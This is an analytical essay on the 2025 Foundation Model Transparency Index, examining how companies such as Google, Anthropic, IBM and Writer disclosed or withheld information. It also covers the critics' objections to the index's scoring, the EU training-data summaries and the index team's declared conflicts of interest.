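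Companies that took part also left many questions unanswered. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google did so for 30. Google often explained why. It kept its compute and model architecture private to protect trade secrets and prevent reverse engineering, and its total costs private because it considers them highly confidential. It also pointed out that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company wrote that detailed reporting on training data could "facilitate data poisoning and privacy-related attacks." In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it.

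The poisoning argument partly justifies withholding a list of websites. An attacker couldn't use the dataset's size or mix of languages to decide where to plant anything, so the argument is a much weaker reason to withhold those, and Google earned no point for either.

On compute, Google argued that the number of operations and the number of parameters "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" when combined with the architecture and a summary of the training data. That is a reason not to publish all four together, but Google did not earn the points for disclosing Gemini 2.5's size and architecture, so competitors would have learned much less from a compute figure alone.

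Anthropic's stated reason for withholding information hardly varies. For 27 indicators, the report on Claude 4 describes the information as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property." The index team prepared that report, so this explanation could be the researchers' own summary, but it probably came from Anthropic. Wan and colleagues attribute it to the company, which worked with them on its entries after seeing its initial scores. The version that Stanford CRFM published also contains remarks in the company's voice, such as "we do share results on language performance."

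One of those remarks is an objection to the index itself, that naming the sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible." The index team has always accepted that disclosure and good conduct are different. But outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic licensed its data responsibly without knowing who it licensed the data from.

### What IBM's answers prove

IBM answered every upstream question that Google and Anthropic declined to answer. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company names its five largest public datasets and the four organizations that license data to it. It also gives the compute for the final training run (5.66 × 10²³ operations), the share of compute that went to each activity, and the share of staff on each team.

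So a company can publish these facts and stay in business. But IBM probably had less to lose than Google would. Most of IBM's figures describe Granite 3.0 8B, a small model that took about as much computation to train as AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2. Google's methods for training a leading model are presumably worth more to a competitor. IBM's report is therefore better evidence that disclosure is possible than that it would do Google little harm.

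Wan and colleagues explain the difference partly by incentives. Copyright suits discourage developers from describing their training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such suit. Publishing evidence of a model's risks could expose a company to claims from people the model harms, whereas publishing evidence of its capabilities helps sell it. IBM, by contrast, warns customers in its marketing that some models were "trained on pirated data." IBM says its score reflects the transparency that guided the Granite project from the start, and both explanations could be true.

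Five of the 13 scored companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. They ranked fourth through seventh and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. This is a plausible guess about their motives.

In December 2026, Ritchie argued for publishing training compute so that the public could tell how much AI progress comes from using more compute and how much comes from finding better ways to use it. Growth in compute depends on chip factories, data centers and power grids, which take time to build. Better methods face fewer such limits, so if they are the main cause, progress could become much faster. Outsiders can't tell which cause matters more because they mostly rely on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Those estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and half of the models have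 no estimate.

Competitors could do the same calculation, which is close to what Google fears. But a single compute total would show them how efficient Google's methods are, not the methods themselves. Companies also wouldn't have to invent a way to measure compute, since Google told the index team that it endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method.

### The EU's rule on training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data, and the EU's AI Office has issued a template for it. This applies even to developers that have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. According to Wan and colleagues, the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, with penalties from August 2, 2026. They aligned the index's data indicators with the template and expected scores to rise in the next edition.

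Google (2026) has published such a summary for Gemini. In a copy dated July 21, the company confirms that it used web crawlers, links to a list of them, and gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge. It lists the crawlers' purposes as building search indexes, "other product specific crawls" and analysis. These purposes cover Google's crawling in general, so readers learn little about what the company collected for Gemini. If other developers answer the same way, the law may produce many completed forms but little new information.

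### Documentation or openness

Some researchers thought the index used the wrong questions. Lambert (2023) made this case with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, within days of the first edition. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, hosts a corrected version of their critique. They disclosed in the text that each of them had worked on BLOOMZ, the model for which the index had given Hugging Face 53 points, or belonged to an institution that had.

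The critics' main objection was that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Machine learning researchers usually call a project transparent if it releases its data, model and evaluation procedures. The critics estimated that a project could prioritize all three and still score as low as 30.

They offered GPT-4 as an example of the reverse. OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model, yet GPT-4 earned half the points for methods and basic model properties. The critics thought it would have scored zero on a research community's index. A zero would be too harsh on an index that also covers usage policies and documentation, but their criticism about methods was reasonable.

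The critics also calculated that releasing the weights and the training data was worth only three points out of 100. The index team replied that developers of open-weight models could earn points on six indicators by releasing their weights. The critics found that GPT-4, a closed model, had earned five of those six points, so only one depended on releasing the weights. Providing access to the training data earned the other two.

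Their count was right, but weights don't replace the other disclosures. Researchers can use them to test a model, but not to find out who labeled the data or how much energy the training used. In 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released their weights and averaged only 30 points. Wan and colleagues now treat openness (public access to at least the weights) as separate from transparency (public access to information).

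The 2025 criteria partly reflect the critics' position. They require developers to release the code and prompts for their tests of capabilities, risks, and measures that reduce risks. Only IBM met this requirement for risks, and no developer met it for measures that reduce them. Developers can also earn a point for releasing code to train and run the model, even if it isn't the code they used.

About three points still depend on the weights and data themselves: one for open weights, one for giving a third party access to the data, and one for describing the data well enough for others to replicate it. IBM earned the access point by naming Schellman, which examined the data as part of a certification audit. IBM does not give the public its full training data. An auditor's access may reassure customers, but it isn't what the critics meant by research openness.

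### The dispute over BLOOMZ

The critics rescored BLOOMZ and gave it 85 points instead of 53. Part of the difference came from documents they said the index team had overlooked. For example, the BLOOMZ paper named the owner of the computers used for training, and the model card linked to detailed descriptions of the data. The critics also counted at least seven points that BLOOMZ had lost on usage and behavior policies even though its license covered those subjects.

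The critics also identified more than ten questions that did not make sense for a research project. Hugging Face, for example, could not know how many people used a model that anyone could download, and secretly monitoring them would have been a breach of trust. The index team told the critics that it would award points on the user data questions to a developer that stated it did not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might later ask about.

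The figure of 85 needs some caution because the critics had ties to the project they were grading. Their first version gave a score of 87. In that version, they also complained that BLOOMZ had lost points over data workers' wages and locations, although the index had awarded BLOOMZ the point for wages. They removed that passage from the corrected version.

StarCoder, another open collaboration involving Hugging Face, scored 85 on the same indicators in 2024. Its developers had the advantage of writing their own report, but the result still makes it likely that BLOOMZ deserved well over the 53 it received.

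Two features of the 2025 edition address much of this complaint. First, the team excludes nonprofits, universities and other developers that are not companies, because their practices differ from those of profit-seeking firms. This avoids unfair questions, but it also means readers can't compare companies with the research groups that may release the most. Second, a developer that lacks some facts can get credit for naming the supplier that holds them. This answers another of the critics' objections, that a developer renting computers from a cloud provider may not know how much energy they use.

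Wan and colleagues thank three outside researchers, including Lambert, a leading critic, for reviewing the 2025 indicators. They don't say what Lambert recommended, so the acknowledgment doesn't show that Lambert was satisfied.

### Can a company game the checklist?

The critics called the index "pay-to-win." They expected companies to hire staff to write something under each heading, whether or not it was useful. This would favor large firms over small ones. They also worried about a question on detecting machine-written text, because no reliable method existed and companies might exaggerate how well their own methods worked.

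The scores don't support the prediction about large firms. In the published 2025 totals, the six established technology companies averaged 41 points and the seven startups averaged 40. The detection question also didn't lead OpenAI to exaggerate in 2024, when it earned the point while admitting that it had withdrawn its tool.

Effort does raise scores, though. After seeing their initial results in 2025, companies clarified or changed their answers on an average of 19 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Presumably the gains came partly from new information and partly from companies learning what the scorers wanted.

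IBM modeled its report on the team's sample answers, but its compute, energy and cost entries contain figures it could not have copied from them. On payments for licensed data, however, IBM used the sample's wording almost exactly. It wrote that it could not disclose its terms with one supplier, Webhose, "due to contractual terms that prohibit public disclosure," and earned the point. Anthropic scored 0 on the same indicator because it called the information proprietary without citing a contract. This rule may therefore reward companies for secrecy they agreed to when they signed a contract.

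### Equal weights and unchecked statements

Each indicator is still worth one point, so publishing the terms of use counts as much as publishing the size of the training data. Wan and colleagues also average each developer's scores across 15 large topics, giving each topic equal weight regardless of how many indicators it contains. This changes the ranking only slightly. The top four stay in the same order, Amazon moves ahead of Google, Meta moves ahead of DeepSeek, and xAI and Midjourney are no longer tied.

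The weights matter more to readers who care about a particular part of the index. For example, Anthropic came fourth overall but earned only three of the 34 upstream points, while DeepSeek finished 14 points behind Anthropic overall but earned at least seven upstream.

The critics had also suggested error bars to show where scorers disagreed. In 2025 the two scorers initially differed on 138 of 1,300 decisions, or about 11 per company, but the team still published a single total for each company.

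A harder problem is that the team scores what companies say, which outsiders often can't verify. Lambert raised this in 2023, particularly about closed models. Readers can at least check whether some of the figures are consistent with each other. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for each token of data. For IBM's model, with 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, that gives about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, very close to the figure IBM reported.

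IBM's training figures fit together less well. The company reported 832,102 chip-hours on 768 chips over 120 days, but that many chips running continuously for 120 days would total 2.2 million hours. Either the chips were idle or doing other work for most of that time, or the figures cover different periods. The scorers accepted both figures. Calculation also can't test statements such as Writer's claim that its model "does not retain any user data."

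### Points for missing information

Writer scored all five available points on usage data, and IBM scored four. The reports from Stanford CRFM show how the companies earned these points.

| Question | Writer's answer | Writer's score | IBM's answer | IBM's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which distribution channels supply usage data? | "Not disclosed" | 1 | Has no access to external usage data | 1 |
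| How much usage is there? | "No disclosure to company" | 1 | Same answer | 1 |
| What kinds of queries do people send? | "No disclosure to company" | 1 | Same answer | 1 |
| What is the policy on keeping and deleting data? | Model retains no user data | 1 | Describes its policies and deletion requests | 1 |
| Where do people use the model? | "No disclosure to company" | 1 | Lists regions; most use of its own platform is in the US | 0 |

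Seven of their nine points are for answers that contain no usage data. Without those seven, the average for all 13 developers on this topic would fall from 25% to 14%. The last row is the oddest because IBM gave more information than Writer but scored lower. Writer's first answer doesn't even say that the company lacks the information.

Writer's claim to have no figures on usage also seems inconsistent with its other answers. It reported about 40,000 monthly users of its platform, said roughly 75% of usage came from businesses, and mentioned having "usage analytics."

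Writer also earned a point for saying that it had no public bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. That credit is easier to defend, because readers learn something definite about the company. But credit for missing information has little effect on the ranking. IBM earned six of its 95 points by saying that it lacked information about usage and impact or could not share it, and it would still have come first without them.

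### The researchers' declared interests

Wan and colleagues declare several ties to companies that the index has scored. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, but they state that the scores were final by then, that he took no further part, and that Bommasani reviewed his contributions. Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024, and Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020. Percy Liang was a postdoctoral researcher at Google in 2011–12, consulted for Microsoft until May 2023, and co-founded the AI company Together AI. Bommasani was also one of the 13 people who wrote the EU's code of practice.

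The Stanford center that runs the index and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the highest scorer. The team says these partnerships did not affect the results. Readers can partly check this, because the published reports include a justification for each score. The inconsistent scoring decisions don't all favor IBM. IBM lost the point for geography, while Writer earned it with less information. But IBM earned the point for government contracts by saying that it could not share customer details without consent, while Writer scored 0 for a vague description of its government users.
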